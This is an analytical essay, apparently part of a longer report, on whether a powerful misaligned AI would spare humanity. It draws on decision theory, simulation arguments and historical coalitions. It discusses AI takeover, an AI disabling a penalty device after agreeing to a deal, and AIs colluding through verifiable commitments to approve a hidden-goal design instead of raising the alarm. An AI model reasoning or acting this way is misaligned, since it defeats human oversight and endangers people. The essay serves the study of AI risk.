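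People might instead penalize an AI for breaking its word. Suppose they had a device that would destroy a tenth of the prize if the AI attacked. With a 99 percent chance of winning, the AI's losses from fighting would rise from 2 to 12 percent of the prize, and the most it would be willing to leave people would rise from 3 to 13 percent. The device would have to stay out of the AI's reach, and the AI would have to believe that people would use it. An AI that was still gaining power would have good reason to agree to the deal and then look for a way to disable the device.

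## The case that no agent can be sure it is the strongest

A dominant agent would concede less in a settlement as its lead over its neighbours grows, but another possible reason for restraint does not depend on that lead. An AI more powerful than everyone else on Earth combined is dominant only among the agents it knows about. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so an AI elsewhere may have had a head start of millions of years. The AI on Earth may also be living in a computer simulation that someone could switch off. If either is true, it would be as weak compared with the stronger party as people are compared with it.

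An AI that cannot be sure it is the strongest would want the strong to spare the weak, so it has a reason to follow that rule itself. In ordinary reciprocity, people return favours to whoever did them, but the people this AI spares can never repay it. It hopes instead that a stronger party will find out how it treated them, perhaps by reading its records, examining its code or meeting the survivors. The stronger party might reward the AI because it too could one day meet something stronger.

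### The expected-value test

Let e be the share of its future resources that the AI gives up by sparing the weak. Let q be the chance that it will face a stronger party that punishes harshness, and L the share of its resources it would then lose. Harshness costs it qL on average, so sparing the weak pays when

qL > e

With q = 0.01, L = 0.5 and e = 0.001, the AI loses 0.005 on average by being harsh and 0.001 by sparing the weak, so it should spare them. With the same L and e, this holds for any q above 0.002.

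The result depends heavily on e, which may be tiny for an AI that plans to expand into space. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that, because the universe is expanding, each year of delay permanently loses the AI about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of everything it could reach. Other civilisations might also claim space during the delay. Matolcsi thinks the nearest expanding ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise one of them would have taken Earth already. He concludes that a year's delay loses the AI at most one part in 100 million.

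This changes the problem of the early years, when any resources left to people slow the AI's growth. If the AI's economy doubles every year, starting with half of Earth's resources rather than all of them delays it by one year. Starting with 3 percent delays it by about five years, a loss of one part in 20 million by Matolcsi's upper figure. The table assumes that the stronger party would take half of everything the AI had.

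| What the AI gives up by sparing the weak | Lowest chance of punishment at which sparing pays |
|---|---|
| A third of all it will ever have | 67% |
| 3 percent | 6% |
| 0.1 percent | 0.2% |
| Five years of expansion | 1 in 10 million |
| One year of expansion | 1 in 50 million |

An AI confined to Earth would be near the top of the table, and one with access to the stars would be near the bottom. But people left alive might also build a second AI or sabotage the first. If this gave the AI a one in a thousand chance of losing everything, e would be at least 0.001 even if the land were worth almost nothing to it. The AI could lower the risk by watching people and keeping them from building rivals, so an AI that spared them for this reason would probably not leave them fully free.

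### Cooperation without contact

A more radical version of the argument doesn't require agents to ever meet. In acausal cooperation, agents that cannot communicate or affect one another follow a shared rule because each expects others who reason the same way to reach the same conclusion.

Suppose two people sit in separate rooms. Each can either keep $10 or have the organiser pay the other person $30. Whatever the other does, each is $10 better off keeping the money. But if they reason in exactly the same way, they will make the same choice, so each gets $30 if they give and $10 if they keep. If they make the same choice with probability r, giving is worth 30r on average and keeping is worth 10 + 30(1 − r), so giving is better when r is above two thirds. The two therefore need to think alike for giving to be the better choice, but not perfectly alike.

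The AI researcher Andrew Critch applies this idea to whole civilisations in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). He thinks a civilisation would do better to ask what most others would want than to bargain with them one at a time. It could then also help settle which rules the others follow, by refusing to deal with those who break them. In the usual story, one civilisation cares about animals and another about paperclips. Each simulates the other, works out that it would accept a deal, and makes some of what the other wants. Critch thinks this story overrates both simulation and one-to-one deals. The computation needed to simulate someone who is simulating you grows quickly.

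Critch thinks that proofs could replace simulations, using a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone keeps a certain rule. Suppose all the agents are built to keep the rule once they can prove the claim "if there is a proof of x, then x is true." If a proof of x existed, anyone who had it could easily prove the claim too, so everyone would keep the rule and x would be true. This reasoning proves the claim, so all the agents keep the rule, without an endless chain of "I will if you will".

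The lemma requires everyone to be built this way and to know that the others are. Agents that have never met cannot check this, so they would need a rule obvious enough for each to guess. Critch proposes respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, network firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch expects many civilisations to arrive at this rule because living things depend on boundaries to exist. Under the rule, aliens should get people's consent before visiting Earth, and an AI that seized Earth would be committing a large-scale violation.

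Critch does not expect this to keep people safe. People often break such norms, and Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai adds that most of the participants might be misaligned AIs that other civilisations built by accident, which makes it harder to guess what they would agree on. Another commenter expects aggressive expanders to control most of the resources, and so to have the most to offer anyone who pleases them.

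### Bostrom's cosmic host

In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) also imagines norms on the largest scale. The "cosmic host" is whatever being or set of beings has preferences that prevail across everything that exists. He thinks there probably is one, because it could exist in several independent ways. People may be living in a simulation, the universe may be infinite, there may be other universes, or there may be a god. He is much less confident that the observable universe contains another civilisation, which he thinks is arguably unlikely.

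The host could influence an AI it cannot reach. If the AI values paperclips wherever they exist, a distant member of the host can choose whether to make some based on how it predicts the AI will behave. An AI that understood this would take the host's wishes into account. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI would be better than people at working out those wishes, and might be more willing to follow them.

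But Bostrom argues for deferring to the host, and the host may not care about the weak. He lists several ways the host might count votes, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per unit of usable energy, and more votes for the more powerful. Under the last two, people would have almost no say. The host's members might also be in conflict and have no common norms. So even if a host exists, an AI can infer little from that about how to treat people unless it has some idea of the host's values.

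### Simulators with a known preference

Matolcsi proposes a way to supply that missing information. He imagines that people build an AI that shares their goals and then settle much of the universe. He argues that they should then run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI, and watch what happens when a misaligned AI takes over. The simulators would give ten real planets to an AI that does people no unnecessary harm and rewrites its own code so that it will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that harmed people could expect at best a computer to run on. A misaligned AI that took over the real Earth could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it would have reason to spare people too.

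Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. The idea improves on the general argument because the AI can guess who the judges are and what they want.

If the AI values all planets equally, sparing people loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if it is in such a simulation. Sparing people is therefore worthwhile if its chance of being in one is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Suppose that people keep control of AI in only one of every hundred civilisations like this one, and that each of those civilisations runs 1,000 simulations in which an AI takes over. There would then be 1,000 simulated takeovers for every 99 real ones, so an AI that had just taken over would have about a 91 percent chance of being simulated.

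One reader objected that victorious AIs, controlling 99 percent of the worlds, could easily run more simulations than people could and reward harshness in them. But a planet is worth far less to such an AI than humanity's survival is to people, so it would make no sense for the AI to give up a thousand planets to keep one. The reader also argued more generally that simulations cannot get the weaker side a share much larger than its chance of winning. A 1 percent chance would still be plenty if sparing Earth takes only one part in 100 million of what the AI controls.

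The proposal fails if people's chance of success is tiny. Matolcsi quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who suggests that humanity's success might be as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, or about 1 in 38 billion trillion. The survivors could then hardly obtain one star for everyone who lost, even by trading away all they had. Matolcsi replies that the relevant chance is that of any civilisation broadly like this one, and that it is much higher than humanity's chance from its position on the eve of a takeover.

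It is also unclear whether the successful civilisation would keep its side of the deal. Once it was safe, it would gain nothing by giving planets to simulated AIs. Matolcsi promises to give planets from his own share, but worries that his future self will find better uses for them. Readers replied that no one alive today can bind a future self to such a promise. One commenter answered that a young AI would not know whether the promise would be kept either, so it would put the chance at one half and still accept the deal.

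### Judges who want the opposite

Nobody has yet found evidence of older AIs or simulators. That alone does not defeat the argument, since even a small q can be enough. But without evidence it is also hard to rule out a stronger party that would punish mercy. A conqueror looking for useful recruits might reward whichever AI grew fastest and waste nothing on the weak. If q₊ is the chance of facing a party that punishes harshness and q₋ the chance of facing one that punishes mercy just as severely, the test becomes

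(q₊ − q₋)L > e

With q₊ = 0.01, L = 0.5 and e = 0.001, the AI should still spare people if q₋ is 0.007, but not if it is 0.009. The decision depends on the difference between q₊ and q₋, and nobody knows how to estimate either.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the same mechanism "anthropic capture", in which someone gains influence over an AI by committing to simulate it, and notes that people or AIs might try this. A government, a criminal group or a rival AI could each promise rewards for its own purposes, and an AI that gave in to one such promise would have to weigh them all.

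Matolcsi thinks the descendants of people would stand out among possible simulators because they would be most interested in this moment of Earth's history. That is plausible, but a misaligned AI that conquered the universe might be just as curious about its own origins. Still, simulators are probably more likely to reward mercy than to punish it. Fear of something stronger gives powerful agents a reason to reward mercy, and it is harder to think of a common reason for punishing it. If sparing people means giving up only a few years' expansion, the chance of reward needs to exceed the chance of punishment by only one in a million to make mercy worthwhile.

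### Drawing the line above people

A strong agent could accept that the strong should spare the weak and then define "the weak" in a way that excludes people. It might protect every agent able to travel between stars and treat everything below that level as raw material. It would keep the resources that sparing people would require, and it could still ask stronger agents to spare it.

Defenders of the argument reply that if an AI excludes people because they are weak, it sets a precedent for a stronger agent, such as an older AI, to draw the line higher and exclude it too. Since the AI does not know where others will draw the line, only a rule that excludes no one for being weak is certain to cover it.

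This argument works only if the AI might really fall below the cut-off for cooperation. If the cut-off were interstellar travel, the AI would pass and people would not. Any agent that could come to Earth would also pass, so these agents could cooperate with one another and lose nothing by excluding agents that can't travel between stars. People have drawn a similar line with farm animals, killing tens of billions of them a year, even though people too could wonder whether something stronger exists.

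Let u be the chance that the stronger party's rule extends to beings as weak as people. Sparing people is then worthwhile only if quL > e. With the original numbers, u has to be above 20 percent, which is a high threshold. If sparing people means giving up only one year of expansion, u has to be above only 2 in a million. An AI that had to give up so little might spare people simply because it was unsure whether the rule covered them, much as someone might pay a few pence to insure a house.

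A comment on *Acausal normalcy* suggests counting as partners all those who honestly try to work out the shared norms and keep them. This rule would exclude exploiters instead of the weak. It could also exclude beings that have never thought about such norms, including most people.

Matolcsi's simulators are the exception, because the descendants of people would draw the line below people.

### Ruthless expanders and long distances

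An AI is most likely to meet the agents that expanded fastest, and those may be the ones that never slowed down to spare others. If a ruthless agent also wins when it meets an AI that held back, the AI gains nothing from its restraint.

How much restraint weakens an AI depends on whether it delays the AI's expansion once or slows it permanently. An AI that started a year late would be only a tiny fraction smaller after 100 million years. But one whose frontier moved 1 percent more slowly would always hold about 3 percent less space, because volume grows with the cube of the radius. Under the contest formula with m = 2, that would reduce its chance against an otherwise equal rival from 50 to about 48.5 percent. It could make up the difference by joining forces with others that also keep the rule, if any are within reach.

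Distance is a bigger problem. Two expanders that start 100 million light years apart and travel at almost the speed of light would still need about 50 million years to meet. The expansion of the universe lengthens the journey, and beyond a certain distance they would never meet. Even a very patient AI might ignore an event so remote. If it valued each year a millionth less than the year before, it would multiply a loss 50 million years away by about 2 × 10⁻²², which is far too small to justify any sacrifice. Thompson's AI, which preferred taxing people to looting them at a discount factor of 0.9 a year, would ignore such a meeting.

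Distance does not weaken the simulation argument in the same way, because simulators could step in at any time. It also does not affect acausal cooperation, which does not require the agents to meet.

### At the top of the hierarchy

If a strongest agent exists and knows it is the strongest, it has no reason of this kind to spare anyone. The second strongest can work this out, so it expects no mercy from the strongest whatever it does, and gains nothing by being merciful itself. The third strongest can reason in the same way, and so on down to the AI on Earth.

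Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, suggests a way this unravelling might be prevented. Simulators may themselves be simulated, and if nobody can be sure of being at the bottom level of reality, everyone has to consider that someone below may reward or punish them. Even the civilisation that really is at the bottom then has a reason to behave well. That gives those above it more reason to do so too, and the effect reinforces itself. Bostrom presents this as speculation, and adds that the implications of living in a simulation are not all that radical.

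His argument depends on the doubt lasting. In the later paper, Bostrom notes that some of the self-interested reasons for following cosmic norms depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation might no longer have. He compares this to choosing rules before knowing one's place in society, when selfish people have reason to choose fair ones. An AI that had explored a few galaxies and found them empty could lower its estimate of q. With e = 0.001 and L = 0.5, it would stop sparing people once q fell below 0.2 percent.

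An AI also has good reason to put off the decision. It could leave people alone while it improves itself and investigates, then seize Earth if it finds no one to fear. Matolcsi tries to prevent this delay by making timing part of the test. The simulators reward only an AI that binds itself before it becomes much smarter, and they fail any AI that tries early on to find out whether its world is real. An AI that expects no such deadline loses very little by waiting, so it might leave people alone only until it learns that it has no one to fear.

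### Which decision theory the argument needs

Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should care about what its choice reveals as well as what it causes. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. A causal agent in the room with the $10 keeps it, because giving it up would not change the other person's choice.

Acausal cooperation needs a different decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, so it cooperates if they are similar enough. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows whichever policy would have been best to adopt before it learned which situation it was in, so it can keep a bargain that looks bad by the time it comes due. An updateless AI that had judged Matolcsi's deal worthwhile in advance would go on sparing people after learning that its world was real,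 and an updateless civilisation would reward the simulated AIs after it was safe. It is unclear, though, how much of what it knows an updateless agent should disregard. It will be generous if it reasons from a point at which it could as easily have been weak as strong, but not from one at which it already knew it would win.

The number of simulations also matters differently to causal and updateless AIs. A causal AI spares people because it thinks it is probably in a simulation, so running more simulations makes it more likely to spare them. An updateless AI adds up what its policy would gain across all the possibilities, so it values a million simulations that give it ten planets each the same as one that gives it 10 million planets.

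Much of the argument survives under causal decision theory. An AI that may meet a stronger party can expect its treatment of people to affect how that party treats it, provided the party can find out. An AI that may be in a simulation can expect its actions to affect how the simulators respond. But causal decision theory gives an AI no reason to please civilisations that it will never meet and that have no power over it. A commenter on Critch's essay doubts that much would be lost without that reason, since people already have an ordinary causal reason to be cooperative, which is that cooperative strangers will then want to deal with them.

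## Do weaker parties actually unite against the strongest?

Weaker parties have faced stronger ones throughout history, so the fear of a coalition is easier to check than the possibility that something stronger exists in another galaxy or is simulating our world, which nobody can check yet. A coalition restrains the strongest agent only if it forms before that agent outgrows it and then holds together. The theory of self-enforcing coalitions explains how rivals may stay apart because they fear one another, and more ordinary obstacles can also keep them apart.

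### Why rivals may not unite

Scholars of international relations call it balancing when weaker states unite against the strongest, and bandwagoning when they side with it. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) describes how threatened states, instead of balancing, declare neutrality, keep their distance from the victim, appease the strong state or even submit to it. Often they free-ride, leaving others to do the fighting.

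Free-riding can be the better choice even for an agent that strongly wants the coalition to win. Suppose agents of power 3, 4 and 5 face an agent of power 10, and the contest formula with m = 2 gives each side's chance of winning. If the coalition wins, each weaker agent keeps what it has, worth 1. If the coalition loses, each loses everything, whether or not it fought. The coalition wins 59 percent of the time if all three fight and 45 percent of the time without the agent of power 3. Joining therefore raises that agent's expected payoff by 0.14, so it stays out if fighting itself would lower its payoff by 0.2.

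The 3's absence hurts the 4 and the 5 as much as it hurts the 3. If it had joined, the three together would have gained 0.43 for a cost of 0.2. The 4 and the 5 could solve the problem by paying the 3 a little over 0.06 to fight, if they trusted it to turn up.

The incentive to join also depends on how strong the opponent is.

| Power of the strongest | Coalition's chance without the 3 | Coalition's chance with the 3 | What the 3 adds |
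|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 59% | 14 points |
| 13 | 32% | 46% | 14 points |
| 24 | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| 120 | 0.6% | 1% | 0.4 points |

Passing the halfway mark again makes little difference, but against an agent of power 120, almost any loss from fighting is enough to keep the party with power 3 out of the fight. The stronger the opponent, the more a coalition depends on members who will fight for a small chance of winning.

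Bandwagoning, or joining the strongest agent, hurts a coalition more than free-riding does. If the agent with power 3 joins the agent with power 10 instead of staying out, the agents with powers 4 and 5 face a combined power of 13, and their chance of winning falls to 32 percent. Each defection strengthens the strong side and makes the next defection more tempting. The strongest agent can speed this up by offering one rival peace or plunder while it attacks another.

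### Eight case studies

These obstacles might be minor in practice. Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) set the terms of the modern debate, thought that competition between states repeatedly produces balances of power, whether or not anyone aims at them. Most of the evidence for this view came from modern Europe, where no state had managed to conquer the rest.

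*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reports eight case studies of different international systems over more than 2,000 years, including the ancient Middle East under Assyria and the Mediterranean world that Rome came to rule. The results were inconsistent with any general tendency toward balance. Recent versions of the theory left out the factors that best explained why some systems stayed balanced and others fell to one power.

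The study counts against the claim that balance is the normal outcome, which is different from the claim that weaker states often try to unite. Many coalitions can succeed and the system can still end in conquest, because a conqueror may need to win only once. If coalitions had a 90 percent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance of stopping ten in a row would be only 35 percent. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva blog post about a review of four books on the subject, draws a similar distinction, concluding that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive the evidence but that there is a case for keeping a weak one.

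### Qin and the six states

China between 656 and 221 BC is among the clearest failures of balancing. Hui, who also co-wrote the 2007 study, shows that for three centuries the Chinese system behaved much as Waltz would expect. Five states tried to dominate it, and alliances, neighbours or their own overreach stopped each of them before the western state of Qin succeeded.

Qin began as one of the weaker great powers. From 356 BC it introduced universal conscription and heavy taxation, and appointed officials by merit down to the village level. It started 51 of the 95 wars that involved great powers between 356 and 221 BC. It won 47 of those 51 wars and faced an allied response in only eight.

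Qin's six rivals used much of their strength fighting one another. Hui counts 27 wars among them in the same period, and Qin often invaded during these wars. It was also unclear whom they should unite against, because the eastern state of Qi was the leading power after 341 BC and Qin did not catch up until 288 BC. In 284 BC an alliance crushed Qi, with Qin's encouragement. By Waltz's standards this was very successful balancing, but it removed the rival best able to stop Qin.

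Qin also worked hard to keep its rivals apart. In 312 BC it was still weaker than Qi and Chu, which were allies. It offered Chu's king 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi, but after he did, it gave him only six. The king attacked in anger and lost, and Qi did not help him. Before attacking Chu in 279 BC, Qin asked its neighbour Zhao for peace to avoid fighting on two fronts, and Zhao agreed. Qin then invaded Zhao in 262 BC. After failing to break Zhao's army in two years, it bribed officials to have Zhao's best general dismissed, and then won.

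The philosopher Han Fei, who lived near the end of China's Warring States period, thought small states had no good choice, because those that submitted to Qin lost their land piece by piece and those that helped weak neighbours wore out their armies.

### The coalition that beat Napoleon

Napoleon's France came close to following Qin's path, according to Hui, and had most of the same tools, including mass conscription and promotion by merit. Other states at first responded no better than Qin's rivals had. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while Austria and Russia fought, then lost most of its army within weeks of going to war the next year. Austria fought in 1809 while Russia was formally allied with France. In 1812 both Prussia and Austria supplied troops for the invasion of Russia.

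The great powers combined only after that invasion had destroyed most of Napoleon's army. In October 1813 their armies beat him at Leipzig with well over 300,000 men against about 200,000. At Chaumont in March 1814, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 soldiers in the field and to make no separate peace. Britain also subsidized the others, much as the 4 and the 5 might pay the 3 to fight. Napoleon abdicated in April. When he returned from exile a year later, the coalition reassembled within weeks and defeated him at Waterloo.

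Hui gives several reasons why France failed where Qin succeeded. Qin could draw on methods its rivals had developed over centuries, while France had to invent most of its own. For decades Qin did not look especially dangerous, because it had only improved on what others already did, whereas revolutionary France plainly threatened everyone. The states Qin conquered already had orderly administrations that it could turn into provinces. Most European states did not, so France had trouble holding what it won. Qin also conquered with its own national resources, while would-be conquerors in Europe relied heavily on allies. Hui notes that critics regard even the balancing against Napoleon as weak. The coalition came late and succeeded partly because of a disaster its members had not caused.

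### Why no coalition formed against the United States

After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States had no equal. Around 2010 it still accounted for more than 40 percent of the world's military spending. Waltz expected other powers to balance against it sooner or later, but the great powers formed no military alliance to do so. Former Soviet bloc countries sought to join NATO, the American-led alliance, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined first, in 1999.

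William Wohlforth, who led the 2007 study, had argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the American lead was too large for other states to balance against. The United States was ahead in economic, military and technological power, so a balancing coalition would have had to include most of the other major powers. Geography made this harder, because any state in Europe or Asia that armed itself heavily enough to rival the United States would first have alarmed its neighbours, who would have turned to Washington for help.

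Stephen Walt, another American political scientist, had argued in the 1980s that states balance against threats rather than power alone. He considered a state threatening if it was strong, close, well equipped to attack and apparently inclined to do so. The United States was strong, but oceans separated it from most other powers and it had no wish to annex them. Many of the states that could have joined a coalition against it were allies that relied on its protection.

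The two explanations make different predictions. If the size of the American lead kept rivals from uniting, a coalition should appear as the lead shrinks, even if American behaviour stays the same. If rivals didn't unite because they didn't feel threatened, a coalition should follow aggressive behaviour. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a partial test. France, Germany and Russia opposed it, but only through diplomacy, which some scholars call soft balancing. This fits easily with Wohlforth's view that the lead was too large to challenge. It also fits with Walt's view that states unite against threats, since none of the three had reason to think it would be invaded next.

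China's rise has since narrowed the gap. China and Russia declared a friendship without limits in February 2022, but did not promise to fight for each other. Several of China's neighbours have moved closer to the United States even though China is the weaker of the two, which fits Walt's emphasis on distance.

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Jack Levy and William Thompson's study of five centuries of alliances, found that European states often united against the strongest land power on their continent. They united much less often against the leading sea power, which was usually more interested in markets than in territory. Coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller when power was more concentrated in its hands. This agrees with Wohlforth's argument and with the table above, where joining a coalition becomes less worthwhile as the opponent grows stronger.

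Russia and China could each do terrible damage to the United States with their own nuclear weapons, so they had less need of an ally than Austria had in 1813. Other agents facing an AI might lack such a deterrent, which makes it harder to draw a lesson from this case.

### Hunter-gatherers and would-be rulers

The evidence from smaller groups is more encouraging. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed accounts of nomadic hunter-gatherers and found that they usually have no ruler because the adult men unite against anyone who tries to dominate. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the rank and file dominate the strong.

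Much of the control comes before any trouble. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a man who has killed a large animal is expected to say he saw nothing much. The people who come to carry the meat complain about being dragged out for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer explained that a boastful hunter comes to think of others as his servants, and that one day his pride will make him kill somebody.

If mockery fails, the group can ignore the man's orders, shun him, expel him, or move away and leave him behind. The last resort is to kill him. Boehm found reports of such executions among Eskimo, !Kung and Australian Aboriginal groups, among others. Often the group chose one of the man's own relatives to do it, so that no one would have to avenge him. This reduces the danger to the killer, which is otherwise a strong reason to leave the killing to someone else. Boehm describes bands so frightened of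 a violent man or a powerful shaman that nobody dared to speak first.

Boehm knows of no nomadic band in which such a man ruled for life or passed his power on. One shaman in Greenland, who had killed repeatedly, was still unpunished when the explorers' reports about him ended. Boehm admits that his sample is not statistical. He found a few dozen usable accounts in scores of studies, and many of the accounts of executions come from stories that bands told about their past.

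Weaker people's ability to keep a strong man in check depends on how easily they can kill him. Hadza hunters in Tanzania carry weapons made for large game and can ambush a man or kill him in his sleep. Boehm, Barclay and colleagues (1993) point out in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* that a whole community can readily kill a leader who has no bodyguards or loyal police. But some foragers who settled in villages and stored food, such as the Kwakiutl of North America's north-west coast, came to accept powerful chiefs.

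Other animals also combine against strong individuals, though less thoroughly. According to *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, groups of lions, wolves, hyenas and chimpanzees can kill an adult of their own species at little risk to themselves. Chimpanzees sometimes do this to members of their own group. But Wrangham (2021) argues in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* that chimpanzees appear unable to plan the killing of a despot, because planning needs language. People can agree in private on whom to kill and when, which leaves the victim no time to gather allies. Wrangham concedes that nobody knows how often early humans did this. If he is right that these killings depend on private planning, a ruler who could overhear every conversation would be much safer than any hunter-gatherer.

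A threat from outside the group can lead people to side with the strong instead of holding them in check. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* (Ronay, 2025) reviews experiments in which people supported dominant leaders more after being made to think about terrorist attacks or civil conflict.

### How alliances arise without a plan

Boehm's hunters act deliberately, but Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, asked whether alliances against the strong could emerge among individuals who do not calculate at all. They simulated groups of 10 to 30 individuals whose fighting ability varied at random between 0 and 10. When two individuals fought, each bystander had a 50 percent chance of noticing, and at first only a 5 percent chance of helping someone toward whom it had no feelings. Individuals who fought on the same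 side grew to like each other, opponents grew to dislike each other, and these feelings faded with time.

A side's strength was its average ability times the square of its number of members, in line with Lanchester's square law, and its chance of winning was its share of the two sides' combined strength. Five individuals of ability 2 would therefore have a strength of 50, against 10 for a lone fighter of ability 10, and would win 83 percent of the time.

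A small increase in the settings for group size or for how often bystanders noticed fights could take the group from no alliances to at least one whose members always helped each other. After that, success depended much more on a member's alliance than on its own ability. Members of a strong alliance did far better than outsiders, so the group as a whole was still unequal.

Gavrilets and colleagues then let the young inherit their elders' friendships. Within several generations, a single alliance could include everyone, and the strongest gained little more than the weakest. In some runs, the alliance lasted only while its members had at least one outsider to fight. Once everyone had joined, it broke up and the cycle began again. A later simulation, *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, also produced a sudden shift to equality.

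*On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (Gavrilets, 2012) uses a separate model to suggest why a bystander might help a victim even at some risk. When a bully takes a weaker member's food in a small group, the other members lose too, because the bully then has more offspring than they do. Helping the victim therefore benefits the helper, which reduces the incentive to free-ride. The result requires coalitions to be very effective against bullies.

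That condition may not last. Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that early states became unequal when control of weapons, food and information came to matter more than numbers. Under their formula, the five individuals of ability 2 win 83 percent of their fights against the lone fighter. They would win half if strength grew only in proportion to numbers, and about 5 percent if the square law still held but he had an ability of 1,000.

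### Three students and five dollars

Laboratory experiments can separate foresight from friendship and habit. In *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, Jandoc and Juarez (2019) had 132 students in Hawaii play 624 games in groups of three, using the rules of Acemoglu and colleagues. The players had 20, 35 and 45 units of power and usually competed for $5. A majority could throw out the other players, and the survivors split the money in proportion to their power.

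Players who looked ahead should all have stayed together, like the agents of power 3, 4 and 5. If the player with 20 joins the 35 against the 45, its share of the prize seems to rise from 20 to 36 percent, but the 35 can then take everything.

Only about 30 percent of the early games ended with all three players sharing, and in more than half of the first few, a single player took everything. Players with 35 units proposed a pair with the player holding 20 in 73 percent of their opening proposals, and players with 20 accepted an offer to form a pair about half the time. Proposing this pair earned the player with 35 an average of $2.84, against $1.80 for proposing that all three share. So the weaker two often united against the strongest, and one of them often ended up with everything.

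With experience, somewhat more groups shared three ways, about 40 percent in later games. When the last game was for $50, more than 60 percent did, but with only 11 sessions, a simple comparison can't rule out chance as the reason for the difference between high and low stakes. A second experiment, *Too Big to Prevail*, found that being too strong can hurt a player when members may reopen the division of the prize after the coalition has formed. This supports the view that the strongest player may be left out because partners expect it to go back on the deal.

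Unlike students who lose a few dollars in a game, rulers who misjudge an ally may not get a second chance. This could make them either more careful or too frightened to join anyone.

### The few cases of dominance

In nearly all this evidence, the strongest party was a leading agent. None of the students had a majority, and the strongest individual in Gavrilets and colleagues' simulations would almost always lose to the rest of its group combined. A hunter with a bow is a very weak leading agent, since two or three others can usually beat him. Napoleon was a much stronger one, but his enemies outnumbered him once they combined. The United States was ahead of every other state but spent less on its forces than the rest of the world combined.

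Qin did become dominant. Hui judges that from 257 BC, when Qin held about half of the territory, its six rivals could no longer match it even together. But ten years later an alliance under a single commander beat Qin and drove it back to the Yellow River. Qin then used bribes and rumours to get the commander dismissed, and no effective alliance formed again.

In 236 BC Qin gave up its gradual advance for a rapid one. Its strategist Li Si had warned that if it went slowly, the other states might recover and form another alliance. Qin conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC. It was already dominant, but it still feared a coalition, and this led it to attack sooner.

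From the fourteenth century to the nineteenth, Korea, Vietnam and Japan did not unite against China, which had several times as many people as the three combined. They acknowledged its superior rank and mostly ran their own affairs. David Kang, who co-wrote the 2007 study, counts only two wars among these four countries between 1368 and 1841. China invaded Vietnam in 1407 and left after about twenty years of resistance, and Japan invaded Korea in 1592. Critics object that this count leaves out China's many wars on its northern frontier and the Manchu invasions of Korea, which took place while the Manchus were on their way to conquering China. Even so, a state that was probably dominant in its region let its neighbours survive for centuries, and fear of a coalition cannot have been the main reason.

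Two cases are too few to show how dominant agents usually behave, especially since one conquered its neighbours and the other mostly did not. Both were also human states with slow armies, and neither could have replaced its subjects with machines.

### What would settle the dispute

Better counts of past wars would help only up to a point, because when the threat of a coalition works, the strongest state expects to lose and doesn't attack, which leaves no war to count. Historians would have to look for attacks that leaders considered and rejected, and find out why they rejected them, as Gentile did with the American war plans of the late 1940s.

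Researchers could also estimate each strong state's share of power year by year and see what changes as the share rises. If coalitions restrain strong states, the strongest should behave worse as its rivals lose the ability to beat it together. If Walt is right, alliances should depend more on how threatening the strongest state appears than on its share of power. Estimates of ancient armies and harvests may be too rough for this, but the European record is probably good enough to try.

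An experiment could test whether rivals act in time, which history leaves most unclear. The Hawaiian game would need only one change, letting the player with 45 units gain a few more each round until, after several rounds, it outweighed the other two together. If the other two united early, spared each other afterwards, and did so again when the stakes were high, coalitions would look like a much stronger check on power. If they waited, the experimenters could then measure how much the newly dominant player left them. AI agents could play the same game, and they may choose allies differently than students do.

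## Whose side would other AIs take?

The states that united against Napoleon were much like one another, as were the hunters who united against a violent man, and the members of each group could guess fairly well what the others would do. A coalition against a very powerful AI would probably have to include other AIs. Suppose people hold 20% of all power and each of twenty AIs holds 4%. People are stronger than any single AI, but they need at least eight of the AIs for a majority, while any thirteen AIs have a majority without people.

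### Why AIs might leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for more than two decades, expects the AIs to side with one another. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He thinks that once AIs could coordinate by working out what each other's code would do, setting them against each other would stop working, and any group of them could probably behave as a single agent.

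He gives the example of an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and offers people a design for tiny machines. People ask a second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, to check the design. Without finding out what the checker wants, the designer can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains more by approving the design than by raising the alarm. A human checker could not verify the commitment, so the offer would be worthless to them.

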